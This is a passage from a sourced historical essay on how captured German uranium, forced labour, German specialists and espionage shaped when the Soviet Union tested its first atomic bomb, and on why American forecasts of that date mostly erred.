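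The trust controlled nearly all the uranium then being mined, but not all the ore still in the ground. A government that wanted a bomb at almost any price could mine low-grade deposits that no company would have mined for profit, a possibility that American forecasters underestimated. The Red Army also occupied the Ore Mountains on the border of Germany and Czechoslovakia, one of Europe's oldest mining districts, where no contract with Belgium or Sweden had any effect. The first two Soviet reactors needed only about 200 tons of uranium between them, so the stock in a single overlooked warehouse could make a large difference.

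### What the Soviet Union found in Germany

In March 1945 Beria ordered teams of scientists to search Germany for atomic technology and the people who had created it. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, cites an estimate that nearly forty Soviet atomic scientists went. He thinks their absence must have almost stopped work in Moscow for two months.

Two of them, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, learned from the records of a Berlin factory that a company called Rohes had shipped several hundred tons of uranium. They had military counterintelligence arrest one of the company's managers, who after a night of interrogation said the uranium was in Neustadt. Germany had about twenty towns of that name, ten of them in the Soviet zone. In the tenth, the scientists searched a tannery's warehouse and saw only barrels of lead, which was used in tanning. The plant's engineer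 then mentioned that another firm was storing goods in the barrels next to them. Those barrels held more than 100 tons of uranium oxide. A different group found nearly 100 tons more in the bombed Auer works at Oranienburg.

Kurchatov reported a total of about 300 tons of oxide and other compounds.

| Uranium | Tons |
|---|---|
| Oxide available to Laboratory No. 2, May 1945 | about 7 |
| Oxide and other compounds taken from Germany | about 300 |
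| Metal obtainable from the German material | 150–200 |
| First load of the experimental reactor, F-1 | 46 |
| First load of the production reactor, A | 150 |

The two reactors needed a total of 196 tons of uranium, and the German material could have supplied nearly all of it. Oleynikov considers the German uranium possibly the most important factor in speeding up the project.

Two accounts differ on how much time the uranium saved, and both rest on Khariton's memory of what Kurchatov told him. In Oleynikov's version it saved one year. In Chernyshev's, Kurchatov said it brought the start of the reactor forward by "several years". One year fits Kurchatov's written estimate better. If Soviet mines could have delivered 100 tons in 1948, they could probably have delivered the 46 tons for F-1 in 1947, which would have delayed its start by up to a year. The production reactor would also have had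 to wait for its 150 tons, but by then uranium was coming from Eastern Europe. A saving of several years is plausible only if the Eastern European mines would also have failed to deliver.

If every later step had been delayed by a year, the Soviet test would have taken place in the summer of 1950, when the United States had about 300 bombs.

Czechoslovakia agreed in November 1945 to supply the Soviet Union with uranium from Jáchymov, on its side of the Ore Mountains. On the German side, the Soviet authorities ran the mines themselves. By 1949, according to Chernyshev, the Soviet Union had accumulated a quarter as much natural uranium as the United States, and about 73 percent of its uranium had come from abroad, mainly from Czechoslovakia and Germany. But it was now obtaining uranium almost as fast as the United States, with a supply that year equal to 86 percent of the American supply. The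 trust had failed to keep the Soviet Union short of ore beyond the end of the monopoly.

### From the first reactor to the test

The Special Committee that Stalin set up in August 1945 had no legal power of its own. Its members, senior officials and scientists, prepared decrees that Stalin signed as head of the government, usually within a week. A new agency, the First Main Directorate, ran the work from day to day under Boris Vannikov, who had overseen ammunition production during the war.

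The committee had to choose a type of reactor. Natural uranium sustains a chain reaction only if another material, called a moderator, slows the neutrons down. Graphite and heavy water both work. According to Shamberg, a heavy-water reactor needed ten to fifteen times less uranium, and the Soviet Union had very little. Kurchatov nevertheless insisted on graphite. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that Soviet industry could produce plutonium a year earlier this way. Later problems with Soviet heavy-water production suggest that Kurchatov was right. A plant that a German group designed for Norilsk, in the Arctic, did not start up until 1952, and then it filled with foam because its ammonia was dirty.

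The graphite also had to be very pure, because traces of boron absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. The laboratory allowed at most five parts of boron per million, and a Moscow electrode factory had to replace all its equipment before it could make graphite that pure. The factory eventually reduced the boron to less than two parts per million.

In the summer of 1946 Kurchatov's staff began testing pieces of uranium in an army tent. They built four trial versions of the reactor, measured each one and took it apart. The fifth was F-1, a sphere of graphite blocks with uranium set into them in a regular lattice. On 25 December they laid the 62nd layer, and Kurchatov slowly withdrew the neutron-absorbing cadmium rods. At six in the evening F-1 became the first reactor in Europe or Asia to sustain a chain reaction.

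The F-1 reactor contained 34.8 tons of uranium metal and 12.9 tons of uranium dioxide, or about 46 tons of uranium in all. It was close in size to Fermi's Chicago reactor, which used six tons of metal and about 40 tons of oxide. Shamberg writes that F-1 needed six to eight times as much uranium, but he counts only the metal in Fermi's reactor.

F-1 had no proper cooling, so it could run at high power only briefly and made very little plutonium. It was mainly useful for testing materials and settling the dimensions of the production reactor, known as A. Kurchatov had chosen the basic design of A in the summer of 1945, and that December the government ordered the plant that would house it, Combine No. 817 in the Urals. The government therefore committed to a full-scale plant a year before anyone in the country had seen a chain reaction. If F-1 had revealed a serious mistake, the builders would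 have had to start again.

Reactor A started on 19 June 1948 and reached its planned power of 100 megawatts three days later. Such a reactor makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium a day for each megawatt, so A could have made the 6.2 kilograms in a Nagasaki-type core in about seventy days. But producing a finished core took more than a year. The uranium had to stay in the reactor while plutonium built up, then cool until its most intense radioactivity had died away. Plant B, which separated out the plutonium, received its first irradiated uranium on 22 December 1948. Plant V, which turned the purified plutonium into metal, received its first material in February 1949 and finished the two hemispheres of the core in August.

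A design bureau called KB-11 had meanwhile developed the rest of the bomb at Sarov, with Khariton as chief designer. The bureau worked from stolen American plans but still set off more than 100 tons of explosives in its own experiments. On 29 August 1949 the project exploded the bomb on a 37.5-metre tower on the steppe, about 170 kilometres west of Semipalatinsk. The 1945 plan had called for a test in 1947.

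| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reactor | December 1942 | December 1946 | 4 years |
| First production reactor | September 1944 | June 1948 | 3 years 9 months |
| First plutonium from the separation plant | early 1945 | early 1949 | about 4 years |
| First test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |

Both countries took about 32 months to get from first reactor to first test, so the lag hardly changed. The Soviet Union knew that the method worked but had to build its plants in a country ruined by the war, and these two differences seem to have roughly cancelled out. The four-year gap already existed when F-1 started, and F-1 could not have started without uranium. This is the best reason to think that the supply of uranium, more than any later step, determined when the monopoly ended.

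### What compulsion made possible, and its cost

Beria could send people wherever the project needed them. Mellor writes that the NKVD replaced ordinary workers with prisoners in uranium mines and mills. This let the project open mines in places without roads or housing, where few people would have gone by choice. The Soviet authorities also conscripted miners in eastern Germany. German prisoners of war, and later political prisoners, dug uranium at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia.

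About 45,000 people, including prisoners, built Combine No. 817. Chernyshev says they had very little equipment and still took no longer than the Americans. Whether they were as fast depends on when the count begins. The Soviet project took 18 months to get from its first experimental reactor, F-1, to its first production reactor, reactor A, and the American project took 21. But the Soviet builders had a head start, because the decree for the plant came a year before F-1 ran. Reactor A started two and a half years after that decree. The American government took over the land at Hanford early in 1943 and, using paid labour, had a reactor running there in September 1944, well under two years later.

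Forced labour does not seem to have made the Soviet project faster than paid labour would have. It made up for machines, wages and housing that the country could not provide, or that Stalin did not want to provide. It did not help to find ore, and the NKVD's methods uncovered no rich deposits in Central Asia.

The government also offered rewards. A decree of March 1946 promised a million rubles and the country's highest honours to whoever led the development of a proven method for making plutonium. Chernyshev writes that no one was harshly punished when the project missed its 1947 deadline. The project's top scientists could apparently miss a date if Stalin accepted the reason, though they could not have been sure of that beforehand.

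Workers at the plutonium plants had much less protection. According to Chernyshev, hundreds of them received radiation doses of about 1,000 roentgens, half of them girls and young women. Such a dose would kill almost anyone who received it all at once. From 1949 the combine also released radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villages downstream used for drinking water. A state accountable to its workers or to those villages would probably have had to stop or slow the plant.

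### The German specialists

Soviet teams brought back scientists as well as uranium. Some went willingly, to escape hunger or because they expected a short stay with good research facilities. Others had little choice. Two Soviet physicists in colonels' uniforms asked Nikolaus Riehl, the Auer company's chief scientist, to join them in Berlin for a few days, and he spent the next ten years in the Soviet Union. In 1948 two physicists at a laboratory in Obninsk went on strike, and one of them, Karl-Heinrich Riewe, was sentenced to 25 years in labour camps.

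Shamberg counts about 300 German specialists and skilled workers by the end of 1948. Oleynikov gives nearly that number for a single institute on the Black Sea, so the total may have been higher. The Soviet authorities kept the Germans away from the design of the bomb, although Beria at first told the physicist Manfred von Ardenne to build one. Von Ardenne thought that anyone who did so would never be allowed to go home, so he proposed that he work on enriching uranium and leave the bomb to the Russians. Beria's committee agreed after discussing it for half an hour.

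Most of the Germans' work on enrichment came too late for the first test, which used plutonium. Several groups developed the porous barriers for gaseous diffusion, and the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz helped work out how to keep thousands of linked machines stable. In October 1948 the first diffusion plant was producing nothing, largely because moisture made the uranium gas break down into a powder that stuck to the machinery. The directorate called in Hertz and two of his colleagues, but the plant did not deliver any highly enriched uranium until November 1949. The first Soviet bomb to use such material followed in 1951.

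Riehl's group mattered most for the 1949 test, though it was one of the smallest. He had 14 German specialists at Plant No. 12 in Elektrostal, near Moscow, where they turned uranium compounds into pure metal for the reactors. They began with equipment and methods from the Auer company, then adopted a better way of purifying uranium with ether, which Riehl had read about in the Smyth Report, the American government's published account of its project. Soviet engineers contributed a better furnace and probably a better chemical process for producing the metal. The calcium for the process came by air from a factory in Bitterfeld until the autumn of 1946. Riehl received the title Hero of Socialist Labour, the country's highest civilian honour.

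Oleynikov concludes that the Soviet Union could have built the bomb without the Germans, but that they sped up the work. This seems right for uranium metal. Soviet metallurgists had already made small amounts and would presumably have solved the problem eventually, but F-1 was waiting for fuel in 1946, so any delay at Elektrostal would have delayed the reactor. Kovalchuk and colleagues say that F-1 demonstrated the "complete self-sufficiency" of Soviet science and industry. It is hard to see how that can be true when the reactor was built with uranium from Germany and fuelled by a plant that a German team had helped set up.

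### Nineteen kilograms

According to Chernyshev, the Soviet Union had 19 kilograms of plutonium at the end of 1949, while American reactors had produced about 950. The American figure is probably too high. Chernyshev says that four American production reactors were running before the Soviet test, but the Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions* shows that only three were, and that the fourth started in October 1949. He also gives the United States 235 bombs with a total yield of 4.2 megatons, but that is the official yield for 170 bombs.

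American records allow a rough check of the 950-kilogram figure. Wellerstein (2025), in *Manhattan Project fissile material inventories*, reconstructed Hanford's output from a barely legible microfilm copy of a secret graph. He estimates that the plant had separated 102 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1945, 269 by the end of 1946 and 302 by April 1947. After that, it would have had to average 20 kilograms a month to reach 950 by the end of 1949. At the early 1947 rate of about eight kilograms a month, the total would have been about 565. Three reactors at their design power of 250 megawatts each could make about 20 kilograms a month only if they never stopped, and one of them had been shut down in 1946 to preserve it.

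The true figure probably lies between the two. Even the Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944 - 2009* (2012) acknowledges uncertainty about how much plutonium the United States produced in these decades. At either end of the range, the United States had made at least thirty times as much plutonium as the Soviet Union.

The gap in total fissile material was even wider. By the end of 1946, Oak Ridge had shipped more than a ton of highly enriched uranium to Los Alamos. Three years later, the Soviet Union was only beginning to produce any.

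Nineteen kilograms of plutonium was enough for three bombs of the Nagasaki type. In March 1949 the Soviet government ordered a plant that could assemble twenty bombs a year, but reactor A would have made enough plutonium for only about five a year, even running at its planned power without a break. The United States built 264 bombs in the twelve months to mid-1950.

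## How much time espionage saved

The bomb the Soviet Union tested near Semipalatinsk was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and Soviet spies had supplied the plans. Estimates of how much time the spies saved range from less than a year to five years. They vary partly because stolen plans bring a test forward only if the lack of those plans would have delayed it.

### What the spies passed on

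Moscow knew about the bomb before the Manhattan Project began. In the autumn of 1941, John Cairncross, secretary to the chairman of Britain's scientific advisory committee, saw a secret report that confirmed that a uranium bomb was feasible. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Spies Who Spilled Atomic Bomb Secrets*, he promptly leaked it.

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist and communist who had fled Germany for England, offered his services to the Soviet embassy while working on the British project. In 1944 he joined the team in New York that was developing gaseous diffusion. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, describes him as one of only three Britons with complete access to that work. In August 1944 he moved to Los Alamos, where he worked on implosion and attended meetings that covered the whole laboratory's work.

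Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he approached a Soviet agent in October 1944. He thought an American monopoly would be dangerous. Julius Rosenberg recruited his brother-in-law David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, through Greenglass's wife.

Historians learned of a fourth spy at Los Alamos when Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified Oscar Seborer, an army technician with some training in electrical engineering. Their evidence comes mainly from an FBI informant. A lawyer with Soviet connections wrote the informant a note saying that Seborer had handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the note. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, found no record of what Seborer passed on. Seborer's group built the circuit that fired all the detonators at once, and he would have known little about plutonium or the physics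 of the weapon. Carr thinks Seborer's information was about as valuable as Greenglass's and far less valuable than Fuchs's.

*Building the Bombs* (Loeber 2002), a history of the American weapons plants, gives dates for most of the known deliveries from Los Alamos. The last entry in the table comes from Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*.

| Date | Spy | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Cairncross | British report that a uranium bomb was feasible |
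| December 1944 | Hall | The idea of implosion |
| February 1945 | Fuchs | Critical mass of plutonium, implosion, and why a plutonium gun would fail |
| 2 June 1945 | Fuchs | Sketch of the plutonium bomb with dimensions, and details of the initiator |
| 3 June 1945 | Greenglass | Sketch of a mould for the shaped explosive charges |
| August 1945 | Hall | Several papers from Los Alamos |
| September 1945 | Fuchs | American output of uranium-235 and plutonium, and ideas for better bombs |

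Allan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, also gave a Soviet officer small samples of uranium and a written report on what he knew of atomic energy in 1945. He had visited the Chicago laboratory three times and understood some of the problems of building the Hanford reactors.

Fuchs's warning that a gun-type bomb would not work with plutonium may have been the most valuable piece of intelligence. Plutonium from a reactor contains atoms that split on their own and release neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, these neutrons would start the reaction before the two pieces of plutonium had fully come together, and the bomb would blow itself apart with little effect. Los Alamos discovered this only in the spring of 1944, when it received its first reactor-made plutonium, and had to reorganise around implosion.

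Fuchs's report of September 1945 also gave the output of the American plants. Soviet officials could have used it to estimate how many bombs the United States was able to build, a number that most American war planners did not know.

### Checking and copying

By the middle of 1943 Kurchatov had received 237 intelligence documents on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, according to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. In a letter quoted by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), he told Mikhail Pervukhin, the deputy prime minister who supervised him, that the material provided important guidelines and let his researchers bypass some stages of the work. Pervukhin allowed him to show the papers to colleagues who led parts of the project, including Khariton and Kikoin. The documents also covered reactors and the production of uranium metal, so they were useful to engineers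 as well as bomb designers.

Soviet officials worried that the Americans might be feeding them false information. Kurchatov compared the documents with Soviet results. The overlap between Hall's and Fuchs's reports provided another check, because neither man knew the other was spying. A KGB colonel whom Loeber quotes said that when two unconnected sources agree, "you can be certain they are reliable".

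Even so, Soviet scientists repeated the American work that the spies had reported. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, considers the time saved hard to quantify for this reason. In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin leaves open whether the spies saved any time at all, though he thinks they certainly reduced uncertainty. But checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, especially when scientists know that another country has already exploded a bomb of that design.

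The first Soviet bomb, RDS-1, copied the American design to save time. Khariton's team had begun its own design, but he told The Independent decades later that relations with the United States were getting worse and "here was a plan that had already been tested". Arkady Brisch, who worked on the bomb's explosives at Sarov, also says that the team used the American design to gain time. The team tested its own design in 1951, and it was half the size of RDS-1 and twice as powerful.

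Copying still took years. A drawing of the explosive charges could show Brisch's group what to aim for, but the group still had to learn how to make and measure them. Brisch recalls that nobody in the group had worked with explosives before, and that oversensitive detonators caused several accidental explosions. The charges had to produce a shock wave that converged evenly on the plutonium, and the group's first experiments failed to do this. In 1948, results from another laboratory cast doubt on the group's measurements, so the group devised a new method and started again.

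The tested design also made failure less likely. A failed test would have used up more than two months of plutonium from reactor A. If the fault was easy to find, the delay might have been a few months, but a mistake in the basic design could have caused a much longer one.

### What the United States published

Some of the most useful information was public, because Hiroshima had shown everyone that a bomb was possible. Many American scientists argued that this had been the only real secret, since physicists everywhere could work out the rest through their own research. Groves and others replied that a rival would still have to rediscover many industrial techniques. Wellerstein thinks both sides had a point, because they disagreed about what secrecy was for. Secrecy could delay a rival's bomb and make it more expensive, even though it could not preserve the monopoly forever.

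Groves nevertheless approved publishing an official account within a week of Hiroshima. The Princeton physicist Henry Smyth wrote it, and it became known as the Smyth Report. Groves hoped that a clear line between open and secret information would stop journalists and thousands of former employees from revealing more. The report described the methods of separating uranium and the reactors at Hanford in general terms but left out implosion.

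A Russian edition appeared in 1946. Chernyshev gives its print run as 30,000 copies, at five rubles each. He also says that the country's main physics institutes employed only about 340 physicists at the end of 1945. Most readers must therefore have been engineers, students and officials who needed an introduction to an industry their country did not yet have. Gordin describes the book as a checklist of problems for them to solve.

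The Smyth Report, published in August 1945, makes it harder to say how much the spies contributed, because it made public some of what they had reported. Intelligence helped Kurchatov choose the plutonium route in 1943, but he had too little uranium for a reactor until the report came out, and he could then have learned from it that the route worked. The Soviet government could risk ordering its plutonium plant before it had run a reactor partly because it knew that similar reactors had worked at Hanford. Spies had reported on those reactors, but the Smyth Report, which was on public sale, also described them.

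### What the estimates rest on

Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, gave one of the earliest public estimates in November 1950, nine months after Fuchs confessed. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950), Dean said Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. He added that only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". His account is good evidence of how much Fuchs could tell the Soviet Union, but weak evidence of how long Soviet scientists would have needed to find it out themselves.

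The Joint Committee's staff gave a fuller argument in April 1951, estimating that Fuchs, Nunn May, Greenglass and Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born physicist who had disappeared behind the Iron Curtain the previous September, had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. The United States had built three uranium enrichment plants, each using a different process, and only gaseous diffusion had proved worth keeping. The Soviet Union could avoid such wasted effort. The staff thought the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead if its scientists had known early in the war what the Soviets knew by the end of 1945.

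This argument works better for the Soviet arsenal as a whole than for the first test. Joe-1 used plutonium, so help with diffusion could not have brought it forward. The committee's staff acknowledged that Fuchs knew more about uranium-235 than about plutonium. They suggested that Pontecorvo might have filled the gap, but they had no proof that he had spied before he fled.

Brisch says many competent scientists believe that the Soviet Union gained "only a year at the most" from espionage, and that Fuchs himself claimed only to have helped it avoid dead ends. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence. The Carnegie Corporation summarizes his estimate of the time saved more vaguely, as "months or even years". Loeber reports a general belief that the thefts at Los Alamos saved three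 to five years, but admits that nobody knows for sure.

| Estimate | Help it covers | Time saved | First test without that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisch | Fuchs | at most 1 year | by August 1950 |
| Dean, 1950 | Fuchs | 1–2 years | August 1950 to August 1951 |
| Joint Committee, 1951 | Fuchs, Pontecorvo, Nunn May, Greenglass | at least 18 months | February 1951 or later |
| Holloway, 1994 | All intelligence | roughly 2–3 years | 1951 or 1952 |
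| Loeber, 2002 | Spies at Los Alamos | 3–5 years | August 1952 to August 1954 |

Soviet scientists had a reason to play down the spies' help, since acknowledging it meant sharing credit for the bomb. Mark Kramer, a historian at Harvard, says in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* that espionage helped them a lot more than they would acknowledge. But Khariton, who had as much credit to lose as anyone, wrote that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs. Some intelligence officers also played down their own role. According to The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, a senior official of Russia's foreign intelligence service admitted that Soviet scientists had used stolen material, but insisted that the scientists had done most of the work.

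Chernyshev considers intelligence paramount from 1941 to 1945, and the Soviet Union's own efforts more important from 1946 to 1949. This fits the dates of the main deliveries, but scientists used much of the material later. In 1948, the designers were still using the sketch that Fuchs had handed over in June 1945. By Chernyshev's argument about the uranium shortage, the Soviet Union also could not apply much of the wartime intelligence until it had ore, so receiving the intelligence early saved less time than its quality might suggest.

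### The critical path

A bomb project has a critical path, the chain of tasks that sets its finishing date. Time saved on other tasks does not bring that date forward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that designing a bomb takes three years, producing its fissile material takes four, and both begin on the same day. The test comes after four years. If spies supply a design that cuts the three years to one, the designers finish earlier but still have to wait for the material, so the test date does not change.

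Now suppose that the reactor builders would have started with a faulty design and lost a year, so that producing the material would have taken five years. A spy's warning that prevents this mistake brings the test forward from year five to year four. Such savings are also limited, because even if better information cut production of the material to two years, the test would still have to wait three years for the bomb design.

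The Soviet plutonium core was not ready until August 1949, the month of the test, so finishing the bomb's design in 1947 would not have produced an earlier explosion. But the designers did not have years to spare, because they were still struggling with their explosives in 1948. Without the American plans, the design work might well have delayed the test.

The plutonium gun shows how this could have happened. Without Fuchs's warning, Khariton's team might have planned a gun-type bomb and found the problem only when it had reactor plutonium to measure. The separation plant began work in December 1948. Los Alamos took about 15 months from the same discovery to the Trinity test, and at that pace a Soviet team that made the discovery early in 1949 would have tested a bomb in the spring or summer of 1950. The team might have noticed sooner, because the small amounts of plutonium from F-1 could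 have revealed the problem. It also had good reason to check whether plutonium atoms sometimes split on their own, since the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium atoms do.

### Why the savings do not add up

Kurchatov estimated that German uranium saved about a year. Adding that to Dean's one or two years does not show that the Soviet Union would otherwise have needed two or three years more, because a reactor needs both uranium and a workable design before it can start. In the following invented example, espionage makes the design ready a year sooner, and captured uranium does the same for the supply.

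| Help received | Uranium ready | Design ready | Reactor starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Year 3 | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| Espionage only | Year 3 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
| Captured uranium only | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 3 |
| Both | Year 2 | Year 2 | Year 2 |

Taking away either kind of help delays the reactor by a year, so a historian could credit each with saving a year. But taking away both also delays it by only a year, because the delays overlap, so adding the two figures would double the true saving. Savings do add up when one task has to follow another. A year saved in obtaining uranium and another saved later in extracting plutonium would bring the test forward by two years. The Soviet project had both overlapping and sequential tasks, and nobody has separated them well enough to give a reliable total.

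Fuchs and Hall both told the Soviet Union about implosion, so it would still have learned about it if only one of them had spied. Losing one source might have delayed the Soviet bomb only a little, while losing both might have delayed it a great deal. Dean's estimate of the time Fuchs saved may therefore be too high, even if the spies together saved as much time as Dean thought.

### The monopoly without spies

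Without spies, but with the German uranium and the Smyth Report, the Soviet Union would probably have tested its first bomb in 1950 or 1951. The monopoly would have lasted about five or six years instead of four. The 1950 date assumes that plutonium production would have gone almost as well as it did and that the designers would have needed up to an extra year. The 1951 date allows for a longer struggle with implosion, or for mistakes at the reactor and the separation plant that intelligence helped to prevent.

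The Soviet design tested in 1951 somewhat supports the later date. It is an imperfect guide because its designers had learned from copying the American bomb, though the copying had also taken much of their time. Gordin reports that American physicists estimated in 1946 that a capable country would need five years, which also gives about 1951. They considered scientific talent, industry and access to uranium, but not espionage. Their agreement with Holloway is weaker evidence than it looks, since they probably did not know how much uranium the Red Army had found in Germany.

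Without espionage, the first Soviet test could also have come only a few months later than it did, or in 1952. Loeber's upper figure of five years is hard to believe. By the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had a working reactor and enough plutonium for three bombs, so a five-year delay would mean that its designers spent another four and a half years without producing a bomb that worked.

Even a short delay in the Soviet bomb would have greatly increased the American lead in weapons. By the official count, the American stockpile more than doubled between 1949 and 1951, when it reached 438 weapons.

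## How long Americans expected the monopoly to last

On 24 August 1949, five days before Joe-1, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest. American officials, scientists and journalists had been guessing the date for five years. Most of their guesses were too late, though a few were too early. The government's forecasts became less accurate as its analysts did more work on them.

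### The forecasts

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American scientific research during the war, made one of the first forecasts. In 1944 they told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that the Soviet Union could develop a bomb in three or four years, according to OSTI's *International Control*. In April 1945 Stimson told Truman, in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States almost certainly could not hold it indefinitely. On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised on atomic policy, heard from executives of DuPont, Union Carbide and two other companies that had worked on the bomb project. According to Gosling, the committee then assumed a lead of three to ten years.

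Groves gave three estimates in the autumn of 1945, which Gordin has collected. On 28 September he told a War Department meeting that the Soviet Union would need three years to master the science, if it had German help. Solving the industrial problems would take five years of major effort, or seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. It is unclear whether the three years and the five years overlap. By his estimate, a major effort would have produced a bomb in 1950 if they do, or in 1953 if they don't. On 9 October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need 5 to 20 years, depending entirely on how "all-out" its effort was and how little it cared about security. On 29 November he told the Senate that a completely secret Soviet project would probably take 15 to 20 years, and more likely 20.

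Many physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought more highly of them. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that the Soviet Union might take six years to build a bomb. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, and Frederick Seitz estimated five years in 1946. But Arthur Compton, the wartime head of the Chicago laboratory, told a reporter in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote in the same year that it would not have one "for a long time to come", which he called "a bad guess" at his security hearing in 1954.

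The CIA's forecasts of the Soviet bomb came from its Office of Reports and Estimates. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them from October 1946, when the agency's predecessor gave the subject one paragraph in a report on Soviet weapons. The office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was mainly about the Soviet bomb.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Implied date |
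|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Bush and Conant | 3–4 years | 1947–48 |
| June 1945 | Interim Committee | 3–10 years | 1948–55 |
| September 1945 | Groves | 7–10 years at peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| October 1945 | Groves | 5–20 years | 1950–65 |
| October 1945 | Szilard | 6 years | 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 15–20 years in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| December 1945 | Arthur Vandenberg, Republican senator | perhaps 2 years | late 1947 |
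| April 1946 | Vandenberg | no more than 5 years | by 1951 |
| 1946 | Bethe and Seitz | 5 years | 1951 |
| October 1946 | CIA's predecessor | 1950–53 | 1950–53 |
| December 1947 | CIA | almost certainly not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 | 1953 or later |
| May 1948 | Compton | at least 4 years | 1952 or later |
| July 1948 | CIA | mid-1950 at the earliest | probably mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | January 1951 | January 1951 |
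| November 1948 | William Laurence, science journalist | about 4 years | late 1952 |
| August 1949 | CIA | mid-1950 at the earliest | probably mid-1953 |

### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The CIA had no agents in the Soviet Union, and by March 1948 its field officers reported that no useful scientific information was coming out. The analysts, many of them physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, therefore looked for something they could measure and chose uranium ore.

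The Americans' ore figures came from geological surveys made before the war. The best evidence against those figures came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. Lowenhaupt, one of the analysts who worked on the case, describes it in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. In December 1946 an engineer from the plant told the Americans in Berlin that it had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for shipment to the Soviet Union. By mid-January other sources had confirmed this and reported that the Soviets had ordered 30 tons a month, distilled for purity.

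The analysts knew that Riehl's old company had used calcium to make uranium metal. They looked for other uses that could explain the calcium and found none. American firms made only three to five tons a year for non-atomic purposes. German industry had used more during the war, mainly in radio tubes and railway bearings, but had never needed large amounts of distilled calcium. In July 1947 three railway cars of calcium left for Elektrostal, where Riehl was working, and a source at the plant supplied the shipping papers. Later that year an American laboratory tested samples and found them pure enough to make reactor fuel.

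The amount of calcium limits how much uranium metal a plant can make. When the plant heats a uranium compound with calcium, two calcium atoms free one uranium atom. Two calcium atoms weigh 80 units and a uranium atom weighs 238, so 30 tons of calcium can free at most about 89 tons of uranium. Allowing for losses in distillation and processing, the analysts expected 50 to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

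In a report of 1 June 1947 they wrote that the calcium seemed to be for two plutonium reactors with a total power of 500 megawatts, as much as two of the American reactors at Hanford. But they estimated that the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in the ground. They concluded that this was too little for a project of that size and that the Soviet programme was going badly.

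Even if the ore figures had been right, they would have been a poor reason to expect a late bomb, because a shortage on this scale would have limited the size of the Soviet arsenal without delaying the first bomb. In 1949 the analysts assumed that two reactors would need 200 tons of uranium to start and about 500 tons a year after that. The ore they had allowed for in 1947 would have run both reactors for nearly five years. The oxide in hand alone contained about 436 tons of uranium, more than twice what the first two Soviet reactors actually needed.

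The analysts later raised their ore figures. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* that earlier estimates of Soviet reserves had been too low. He now expected at most 20 Soviet bombs in 1955 if the first came in 1953, or 50 if it came in 1950. He did not change either date. By mid-1949 the Soviet Union had received enough distilled calcium for 1,500 tons of uranium, but the ore estimate allowed for a probable 850 tons and a possible 1,320. The analysts reconciled the figures by assuming one large reactor instead of two.

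Lowenhaupt calls the refusal to doubt the ore figures "hubris", and Steury finds it incredible that the office paid so little attention to Bitterfeld. Both criticisms are fair, but the calcium from Bitterfeld showed how large a programme the Soviet Union was planning, not when it would test a bomb. Reactor A, which made the plutonium for Joe-1, had a power of only 100 megawatts, so an analyst who fully believed the calcium figures would have expected a larger Soviet effort than existed in 1949 and could still have got the date of the test wrong.

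The calcium also gave British and American intelligence a chance to sabotage the reactors. In the spring of 1948 Eric Welsh, who led Britain's atomic intelligence, suggested having his agent at Bitterfeld add boron to the calcium. An American wartime plant had made boron in which nearly 90 percent was the neutron-absorbing isotope, compared with 20 percent in natural boron, so a tiny amount would have been enough. The Atomic Energy Commission lent some without paperwork. But Bitterfeld stopped distilling calcium that July, probably because the Soviet Union had started its own distillation plant. The agent would then have had to add much more boron to the undistilled metal, and he refused because he thought he would be caught.

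### A good yardstick and a wrong starting date

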